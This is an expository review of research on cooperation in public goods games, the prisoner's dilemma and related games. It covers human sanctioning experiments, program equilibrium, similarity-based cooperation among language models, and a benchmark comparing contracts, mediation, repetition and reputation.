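In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that participants punished free-riders heavily even though this cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further a free-rider's contribution fell below the group's standard, the harsher the punishment. A selfish person who expects this response has good reason to contribute. The threat works because some of the other players aren't selfish, or at least care about something the payoff table leaves out.

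Not all punishment supports cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants from different places and found that punishing people who behave prosocially is widespread. If contributors are as likely to be punished as free-riders, punishment wastes money without giving anyone a reason to contribute.

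In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, participants chose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Many began in the group without sanctions, but by the end 92.9% had chosen the sanctioning group, and 86.1% contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group used about five punishments for every three rewards.

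That experiment had only 84 participants. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 1,008 people in seven laboratories, and the sanctioning groups again had the advantage in most of the laboratories.

### Language models with a choice of institution

*Corrupted by Reasoning* adapts the 2006 experiment to language models. Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chooses a group, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. Each group's contributions grow by 60%, and its members share the result equally. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent either gives the recipient 1 token as a reward or takes away 3 as punishment. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes fully and nobody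 punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes.

If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, a member who contributes nothing saves 20 tokens but loses about 4.6 from the shared pool, a net gain of about 15.4. If the other six each spend just 1 token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which more than cancels the gain.

Agents see anonymous records of the last five rounds, with identifying numbers that change every round, so no agent can build a reputation. They can't talk to one another. The prompts set no goal, unlike CoopEval's, which instruct agents to maximise points.

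The results varied widely between models:

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People (2006 experiment)** | 18.3 | 92.9% (at the end) | 1.66 | – | – |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
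| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview (reasoning)** | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini (reasoning)** | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

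All four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than any of the reasoning models, and their cooperation tended to grow over the rounds. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero, while o3-mini on low and medium reasoning stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened. The other two switched between cooperating and defecting, but each had only one run, while the rest had five.

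The models' explanations of their contributions show a similar split. The models whose cooperation grew argued for cooperation in 91.5% of their explanations and almost never for free-riding, while o1-mini argued for cooperation in 28.1% of its explanations and for free-riding in 28.3%.

Punishment destroys tokens, so models that contributed a lot did not always earn a lot. Without sanctions, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. o3-mini on high reasoning would have earned about 47.5 per round under this formula, but it earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o mini lost about 7.5 tokens per round to punishment and earned less than three of the five reasoning configurations. GPT-4o hardly punished and earned the most, although Llama contributed 5 more tokens per round.

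Every model used more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. The researchers question whether this reflects an understanding of deterrence or merely a preference for positive interactions. In principle, rewards can deter free-riding if players withhold them from anyone who doesn't contribute. Rewards also don't reduce the group's total payoff, since the recipient gains exactly what the giver gives up. But once the round is over, a selfish agent has no more reason to give up payoff to reward someone than to punish them.

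The follow-up tests provide better evidence that Llama was not responding to deterrence. When the researchers cut the damage from each punishment token from 3 to 1, Llama's average contribution was practically unchanged at 18.8 tokens. It was also about 18.7 when they reduced the growth of the shared pool from 60% to 20%. o1-mini contributed only 1.4 tokens when they raised the growth to 150%, although each contribution then did more good and cost the contributor less. These were single runs, but they suggest that both models' contributions depended more on habit than on incentives.

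The experiment also can't show how much the sanctioning group helped, because every agent could join it. Measuring that would require the same models to play with no sanctions available. They might cooperate even then, since GPT-4o nearly always contributed in Li and Shirado's one-shot game without any threat of punishment.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the division between reasoning and other models has since become less clear. In the baseline tests by Tewolde and colleagues, two newer models without built-in reasoning also free-rode, though they could not punish one another in CoopEval. A model that follows CoopEval's instruction to maximise its own points should refuse to give up points to punish others in a single round. Offering newer models a sanctioning group under that instruction would therefore test whether they enforce cooperation out of habit, as some people seem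 to, or only when doing so earns them more points.

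## Letting players see how the other decides

Rewards and fines encourage cooperation by changing the payoffs. Mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium with the original payoffs if each player learns, before acting, how the other makes decisions. A player can then cooperate only with someone whose decision method leads to cooperation, so a defector loses the other player's cooperation in the same round.

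The clearest case is a game between computer programs, which Tennenholtz described in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. Each player chooses a program to submit, and each program receives the other's source code as input and returns an action. Players can still submit a program that always defects, so they keep every action of the base game, and the payoffs don't change.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

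Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had described similar programs in the 1980s. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with copies of itself.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who deviated earns at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once. As with a mediator, the threat to defect is credible because the program carries it out automatically. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching.

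CliqueBot defects even against programs whose code differs only trivially from its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The copy with the comment works exactly like the original, but the original defects against it. The same happens if two players write the same rule in different programming languages. A player could add a list of other programs to accept, but it would include only those the player had thought of in advance.

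### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more flexible program might run the other program to determine what it does. If both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the loop with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Mutual defection also looks consistent with the rule, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out.

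Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □P be the statement that P has a proof in the formal system FairBot uses. Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

The argument then takes four steps:

1. If P has a proof, a FairBot that faces another FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. Step 1 follows from FairBot's code alone, so the system can prove it. In symbols, the system proves □P → P.
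3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
4. Both FairBots find this proof, so both cooperate.

No matching argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but needs none to defect.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents the same argument as part of a check that two FairBots form a Nash equilibrium. The check must also show that a player can't gain by submitting a different program. If that program defects against FairBot, no proof of its cooperation exists (assuming the system proves only true statements), so FairBot defects and the player earns 1. If it cooperates, the player earns at most 2, which is no more than the player would earn by submitting FairBot.

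The proof depends on what the programs do, not on their exact code. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do many that search for proofs in different formal systems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 where it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore add a second test in a program they call PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a constant defector. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass this test, while an unconditional cooperator fails it. Readers may find it harsh to exploit an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues reply that a cold virus could make its host much sicker but doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to spread it in return.

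No program is best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write another that cooperates with everyone except X. In practice, FairBot also has to limit the length of the proofs it searches. A version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs still yields cooperation, but the search may take too long to be practical. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) adds that when the other program is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

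### Cooperating after a simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) returns to the idea of running the other program and uses randomness to avoid the endless loop. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates without running the other one. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its action.

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each program in the chain cooperates with probability ε without running anything further, so the chain ends after 1/ε programs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. The last program cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty.

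The value of ε can't be too high, because a constant defector benefits each time the program cooperates outright. In the running example, the defector earns 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise:

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

This is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation when ε ≤ 1/2. Cooperating part of the time doesn't help either, because a program that cooperates with probability p earns 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε). For ε below 1/2, this is highest at p = 1, where it equals 2.

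Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, since both start by cooperating and then copy the other player. The chance 1 − ε that a further simulation follows corresponds to δ, the chance of another round, and it must be at least 1/2, as δ must be for grim trigger. More generally, he shows how to turn strategies for a repeated two-player game into programs for the one-shot version.

The method is harder to use with three players, because a program that runs both of the others can start two new simulations at a time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calculates that each simulation then leads to 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the expected total is finite only if ε is above 1/2. But in CoopEval's public goods game, a free-rider facing two such programs earns 1 + ε, so deterrence requires ε to be at most 1/2. No value of ε meets both requirements, so the simple version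 of the program fails in this kind of game, where other mechanisms also struggle.

Players can still cooperate when they choose different repairs to the exact-copy approach, which failed because nobody coordinates the choice of program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that if one player submits the simulating program and the other submits a proof-based FairBot, the pair is also a cooperative equilibrium.

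### Language models that write the programs

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now test such games with players that design their own programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

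Accuracy at this level would be enough in the running example if errors were random. Suppose a player cooperates with programs it judges cooperative, defects against the rest, and judges correctly with probability a. Against it, a cooperating program earns 2a on average and a defecting one earns 3 − 2a, so cooperating is at least as good when a is at least 3/4. But an opponent can write code meant to mislead, which would make errors more common where they do the most harm. The strategies in the test also responded to past moves, which probably makes them easier to predict than programs that read each other.

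Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten matches in a row. Each match was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma or a ten-round Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player, which lowers that player's payoff. Each program received the opponent's code during play, and each agent could study the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

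The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outperform them. When the researchers simulated selection among honest, self-interested and deceptive agents, the self-interested agents took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

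These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium. Every match had ten rounds and the same agents met ten times, so they could reward and punish each other without reading any code, and they seem to have done so. The selection analysis also compares only three types of agent, all running the same model, so it can't rule out that some other program would do better. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma between submitted programs would be a cleaner test.

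### A single number for similarity

Players can rarely see each other's full code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask how much of the benefit remains if each player's program sees only one number measuring how different the two programs are. They call the programs *policies* because each is just a rule that turns the number into an action.

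In their main example, each player's policy has a threshold θ and receives a number equal to the distance between the two players' thresholds plus random noise. The noise is drawn separately for each player, uniformly between 0 and 1. The policy cooperates if the number is at or below θ and defects if it is above. If both players set θ = 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

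Suppose player 1 tries to defect more often by lowering the threshold to 1 − x, with x no larger than 1/2. The thresholds are now x apart, so player 1 cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, and player 2, whose threshold is still 1, cooperates with probability 1 − x. In the running example, player 1 saves 2x by cooperating less and loses 2x because player 2 cooperates less. Player 1 gains nothing from the change, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but not a strict one. If cooperating gave the partner 3 units instead of 2, player 1 would lose by lowering the threshold.

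The main theorem states that, in any two-player game, some measure of difference supports a given outcome in equilibrium exactly when the outcome gives each player at least what that player can secure against the other's harshest play. Full access to code allows essentially the same range of outcomes, and a signal with only two values, 0 and 1, is enough to achieve it. In the proof, each policy plays its part of the outcome when it receives a 0 and punishes when it receives a 1, and the measure returns 0 only for the intended pair of policies.

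A measure specially designed in this way can support odd outcomes. In the running example, one player could always cooperate while the other does so two thirds of the time, for payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for more natural measures. It applies to symmetric games in which, as in the running example, each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. The measure must treat the players alike and be lowest for exact copies, and a player must be able to appear very different while still playing any strategy. Under these conditions, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff, because a player who earned less could gain by copying the other's policy. Repeating the game does not rule out lopsided equilibria in this way.

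To see whether learning systems would reach these equilibria, the researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which the networks had to learn what counts as cooperating. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, they ended at or very near mutual defection. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, so neither would have gained by being the first to do so.

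The researchers then added a first stage of training, in which each network learned to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. With this stage added, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff across the 28 runs was −2.77, a little over halfway from the payoff for mutual defection (−5) to the payoff for mutual cooperation (−1). The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage and then partly unlearned it, which suggests that they can reach the equilibrium but need help getting there.

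### Language models given a similarity score

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models respond to such a number without any training for it. They gave the models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the running example and told them to maximise points. In an added paragraph, they stated that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, that both agents knew this, and that each was still trying to maximise its own total. An earlier version gave only the similarity figure, and the models interpreted it in different ways.

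The researchers tested scores from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, with ten samples of each decision:

| Model | Cooperation as the reported similarity rises |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | From none to full, over several steps |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | From none to full |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls back to none |
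| **GPT-4o** | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | None at any score |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. They had almost always defected in the control that didn't mention similarity, so the added paragraph caused the change.

In a second control, the models were told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini, Grok and Qwen still cooperated to some extent, although they had no information about how similar the other agent was. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from the mere mention of similarity.

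The models' written reasoning gives little sign of kindness. Another model judged that reasoning and found that self-interest was an important consideration for every model at every score, while concern for the group's total was mostly absent. As the score rose, the models more often appealed to the idea that similar agents will reach the same decision, doing so in up to 96% of responses.

### An equilibrium for players who expect a match

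Kundu and colleagues propose a formal account of this reasoning, which they call a *b-similarity equilibrium*. Let b be a number between 0 and 1. A player who considers switching from strategy s to strategy s′ expects the other player to make the same switch with probability b and to stay with s otherwise. In a symmetric two-player game, both players using s is a b-similarity equilibrium if

u(s, s) ≥ (1 − b) · u(s′, s) + b · u(s′, s′) for every alternative s′,

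where u gives a player's payoff from their own strategy, listed first, and the other player's.

At b = 0, the last term disappears and the condition becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s), as in a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, it becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s′), so the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for both.

For the running example, start from mutual cooperation. A player who switches to defecting expects 1 if the other follows and 3 if not:

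b · 1 + (1 − b) · 3 = 3 − 2b.

This is at most 2 when b ≥ 1/2. If both players are defecting, a player who switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other follows and 0 if not. The expected payoff is 2b, which is at most 1 when b ≤ 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium of this kind when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/2. A high enough b thus removes the mutual defection equilibrium, which most mechanisms leave in place when they add a cooperative one.

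Several results fit this account. When the researchers multiplied all payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold unchanged, the models behaved as before. When they raised the payoff of mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10 by making each act of cooperation worth more to the partner, the predicted threshold fell to 20% and then 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply when it had more room to reason.

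The prompt's wording also affected cooperation, which the account doesn't predict. When the prompt gave the agents' difference instead of their similarity (30% different rather than 70% similar, for example), Gemini's behavior barely changed, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

The researchers also tried four other games on five of the models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma:

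| Game | Full cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game** | 1/2 | Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42%. Claude never cooperated. |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 2/3 | Gemini behaved much as in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemma posted 5 only at 100%, and then about 60% of the time. |
| **Stag hunt** | 3/5 | Most models hunted the stag with no score, and low scores made them less willing. |
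| **Chicken** | (only at b = 1) | Models swerved about 90% of the time with no score, and usually always with one. |

Kundu and colleagues suggest that the public goods game is hard because two partners who are each 50% similar will both follow a player's switch only 25% of the time. By their own formula, this shouldn't matter, because each partner who follows adds half a unit whatever the other does. Only the expected number of followers counts, so the threshold is still 1/2. The models' difficulty more likely comes from the reasoning than from the incentives.

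In chicken, Gemma always drove straight when the similarity score was 0%. The argument is that a driver completely unlike Gemma won't also go straight. This treats 0% as a guarantee of opposite behaviour, but in the formal account b = 0 means only that the two decisions are independent.

A b-similarity equilibrium also does not always exist. In the traveler's dilemma, there is none when b is between 2/5 and 1/2. If both sellers post 2, a seller expects to gain by switching to 5, because the rival might follow. If both post more than 2, a seller expects to gain by undercutting, because the rival might not follow.

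### Is one's own choice evidence of the other's?

The number b is based on an assumption that philosophers dispute, namely that a player who considers cooperating counts on the other to cooperate too, even though neither can influence the other's decision.

The argument for cooperating predates the experiments. Barasz and colleagues trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote a version by Howard, who compares two rational players to two good students who must get the same answer to the same arithmetic problem. If both players will choose alike, they get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so each should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this *superrationality*. It is an instance of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome.

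*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by its effects. The other player's decision is already settled or will be settled independently, and defecting earns 1 more whatever that decision is. In a standard kind of example supporting this view, a gene causes both heart attacks and a habit of waking up late. Waking late is then evidence of a higher risk of heart attack, but setting an alarm does not lower that risk. On the causal view, cooperating because one's twin will probably cooperate too is the same mistake as setting an alarm to protect one's heart.

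The comparison with the gene is weaker when the players are copies of one program. Their choices are linked by the decision procedure itself, so a player can't treat its own deliberation as separate from the cause of the other's choice. A third position, *functional decision theory*, builds on this idea and treats the actions of copies as logically tied together. The argument is strong for identical agents, who always choose alike and so never reach the outcomes with payoffs of 3 and 0. It is much weaker for two agents that agree on 80% of some questionnaire, because it depends on how likely the other is to match this particular choice. The economist Ken Binmore similarly objected that a rational player must also be able to cope with opponents who reason differently.

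Both sides appear in the responses that Kundu and colleagues collected. At a similarity score of 80%, Claude sometimes calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. At 100%, it reasoned that defecting was dominant, that the other agent would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. It treated complete similarity as a reason to defect because it fixed its own conclusion before considering the other agent's. That may explain why Claude's cooperation collapsed at the highest scores.

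Models that accept the evidential argument can still disagree about how high the score must be for cooperation to be the better choice. Most assumed that an agent who doesn't match them will defect, which puts the threshold at 50%. Claude's figures of 1.6 and 1.4 are based instead on the assumption that such an agent will do the opposite of what Claude does. Cooperating at a score of p is then worth 2p and defecting 3 − 2p, so the threshold is 75%. Either assumption is possible when a prompt states a percentage without saying what happens the rest of the time.

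Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium as a description of behaviour and don't claim to settle what a rational agent should do. They note that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models were more favourable to evidential reasoning. If that trend continues, similarity may influence models' choices more, whether or not evidential reasoning is correct.

Designers of agents can avoid the dispute. In the games with submitted programs, and in the model of Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, a person chooses the policy before the similarity is measured. A less cooperative policy changes the number the other side sees and so causes that side to defect. A selfish designer who cares only about consequences therefore has reason to submit a cooperative policy.

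### Scores that measure nothing

That argument works only if the similarity score depends on how the agents would behave in the game. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models check this. They told five models that the score came from one of ten sources. Seven were existing tests, covering subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and expert knowledge. One compared how the two agents played the prisoner's dilemma at different similarity scores. The last two were sequences of coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to each agent, so the match between them was unrelated to how the agents would play.

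The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random sequences as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the meaningless score was 100%. Meaningless similarities can also influence people. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

The test is somewhat unfair to the models, though. After describing the coin tosses, the prompt still stated that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, and that this figure described how similarly the two reason about the same strategic problem. It also included an instruction to think hard about how important the test was. A model that cooperated may have relied on that statement of similarity despite doubts about the coins. Reporting only how closely the sequences matched, and leaving the model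 to draw the conclusion, would separate the two explanations.

The researchers also computed real scores for the same five models from four of the tests. In one method, a formula counted how often two models gave the same answer. In the other, each model read the other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, without seeing its own answers. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma with these scores, and their average payoffs were:

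| Source of the score | Formula | Models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral scenarios** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Personality questions** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Decision-theory problems** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Expert-level exam questions** | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often gave different answers to the exam questions, so the formula produced low similarity scores and nearly all of the models defected. When the models judged similarity themselves, they rated each other as similar despite those differences. All similarity scores other than the formula's exam scores were between 62% and 99%.

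Such high scores are hard to justify, because one of the five models was GPT-5.4 mini, which defected at every score in the earlier test. If it shares a score of 90% with Gemini, Gemini cooperates and gets 0, while GPT defects and gets 3. The score is meant to predict this one decision, but its prediction is wrong even though it describes the questionnaire answers accurately.

This also undermines cooperation between models that do respond to the score. A user whose agent scores highly on personality questions could instruct it to defect in every prisoner's dilemma. The score would stay the same, partners would keep cooperating, and the agent would earn 3 instead of 2. So mutual cooperation based on such a score is not an equilibrium among selfish users, even if every agent accepts the evidential argument. Tewolde likewise describes such cooperation as poorly grounded.

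To deter such a user, a score would have to measure how the agents behave in the game itself, under their current instructions. Of the ten sources, the comparison of play in the prisoner's dilemma comes closest, but Kundu and colleagues only told models that a score came from it and did not compute real scores that way.

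## How the mechanisms rank across the dilemmas

In theory, contracts, mediation, repetition and reputation can each support full cooperation in equilibrium, but their results differed widely in CoopEval's tests. On the normalised scale, where 0 is general defection and 1 is full cooperation, contracts averaged 0.801 over the four dilemmas, mediation 0.695, repetition 0.587, Reputation− 0.321 and Reputation+ 0.227. The average with no mechanism was 0.072. Tewolde and colleagues write that such large differences surprised them, partly because simple strategies are enough to sustain cooperation under every mechanism.

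### The order changes from game to game

Tewolde and colleagues report the average payoffs for each game in that game's own units. Converting them to the common scale gives the following scores (the first column is theirs, and the rest is arithmetic from their payoffs):

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
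| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| **Reputation−** | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| **Reputation+** | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| **No mechanism** | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. Across the other three games, the two nearly tie, at 0.78 and 0.77.

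Mediation works less well with three players because a sound mediator contributes only if all of them delegate. Suppose each player independently makes the right choice 80% of the time. All three then delegate with probability 0.8³, or 0.51, and otherwise nobody contributes. Under a signed contract, each player contributes 80% of the time whatever the others do, so the score is 0.80. With two players, mediation would score 0.64, which is closer to the contract's 0.80. A contract also needs everyone's signature, but the models signed contracts more reliably than they delegated.

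Repetition ranks first in the trust game. Contracts may have done worse there because the two players found it harder to agree on one. Averaged over the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, repetition scores 0.83, mediation 0.82 and contracts 0.81, so a benchmark with only those two games would have shown no real difference between the three mechanisms.

### How firm the gaps are

Tewolde and colleagues give a margin of error with each overall score, such as 0.801 ± 0.037 for contracts and 0.587 ± 0.141 for repetition. These margins match the standard error of the four game scores, so they measure how much a mechanism's success varies between games, not how much the results would change if someone reran the same games.

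Variation between games affects how well the ranking applies to other dilemmas. If we treat the four games as a sample of social dilemmas in general, contracts lead mediation by 0.11 on average, with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with no lead. Repetition's lead over Reputation− is more certain, at 0.27 with a standard error of 0.05, because repetition is well ahead in every game.

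The three runs give a rough idea of the noise within a single game. Contracts and mediation differ by 0.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.04 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.03 in the trust game. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the difference of 0.40 in the public goods game is unlikely to be.

In the trust game, repetition leads mediation by 0.08 and contracts by 0.11. That lead is several times its standard error, but three runs are too few to estimate the error well. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition scored 0.77 in the main experiment and between 0.84 and 0.86 in the four variants with a different record length or δ. Chance probably caused most of that difference, and it could also have caused a good part of the lead in the trust game. Repetition's average over these five settings is 0.83, level with mediation and contracts, so the top three may be tied in the prisoner's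 dilemma.

### Different models do best under different mechanisms

The order also varies between models. These are each configuration's average scores over the four dilemmas:

| Configuration | Contracts | Mediation | Repetition | Reputation− | Reputation+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-B** | 1.14 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| **Gemini-R** | 1.06 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
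| **Qwen3 30B** | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Four of the six models did best under contracts. Claude did best under mediation, though heavy losses in the public goods game lowered its contract score. GPT-4o did best under repetition.

Scores vary much less under repetition than under mediation. GPT-4o and Qwen lower the mediation average, while the other four score at least 0.76. Under repetition, even the best configuration scores only 0.65, so low scores aren't limited to two weak players. But a weak player can also lower its partners' scores, so the table can't show how the stronger models would have scored if they had played only each other.

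The two Gemini configurations did best overall but worst under reputation. They were less inclined than the others to open with a defection in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, which probably lowered their scores. Each player in the public goods game earns 1 point when nobody contributes, and under Reputation+ both configurations averaged less than that, so other players must have gained at their expense. A low individual score under reputation can therefore mean that a player cooperated with partners who took advantage of it.

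### The stag hunt nearly reverses the order

In the stag hunt, cooperation is already an equilibrium, so players need only enough confidence in each other to choose it. All the mechanisms raised the average payoff, which can reach 5:

| Mechanism | Average payoff | Share of the gap to 5 closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reputation−** | 4.96 | 97% |
| **Reputation+** | 4.89 | 92% |
| **Repetition** | 4.79 | 84% |
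| **Mediation** | 4.71 | 78% |
| **Contracts** | 4.33 | 50% |
| **No mechanism** | 3.67 | – |

(The last column is arithmetic from the payoffs.)

Reputation may do so well in the Stag Hunt because a partner who sees a record of hunting stag needs no other reassurance. Players don't have to judge whether an earlier defection was a fair punishment, which is the hard part of reading a record in the other games. If so, the models can use a stranger's history when the judgment it requires is simple.

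Contracts rank last, about three standard errors behind mediation. The shortfall comes mainly from GPT-4o and Qwen. Contracts did not help Qwen, which averaged 3.53 with them and 3.56 with no mechanism. The other four configurations averaged between 4.5 and 4.9.

### Selection removes most of the differences

CoopEval also simulates users switching to the models that earn more. The average scores before and after this selection were:

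| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **No mechanism** | 0.072 | 0.021 |

CoopEval doesn't run this simulation for reputation.

No model changes its behaviour during selection, but the score can still rise because the mix of models changes. Suppose half of a population plays grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the other half always defects, with δ at 0.8. Two grim-trigger players earn 2 each per round, and two defectors earn 1 each. When a grim-trigger player meets a defector, the first averages 0.8 and the second 1.4, because only the first round differs from mutual defection. Across the mixed population, grim-trigger players average 1.4 and defectors 1.2, which gives the population a normalised score of 0.3. Selection then removes the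 defectors, and the score rises to 1.

CoopEval's traveler's dilemma shows the same effect. Under repetition, the average payoff rose from 3.08 to 5, the payoff for full cooperation. Gemini-R earned 5 against the population that remained after selection, but Claude would have earned only 3.72 and Qwen 2.67. The average rose because selection shifted the population towards models that already cooperated with one another, not because Claude and Qwen learned to cooperate.

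The result shows that, under these mechanisms, cooperative models can earn more than less cooperative ones, which was not true in the base games. It also suggests that the initial gaps between mechanisms are due in large part to models that use them badly. If users do abandon such models, the choice between contracts, mediation and repetition matters less than the first ranking implies.

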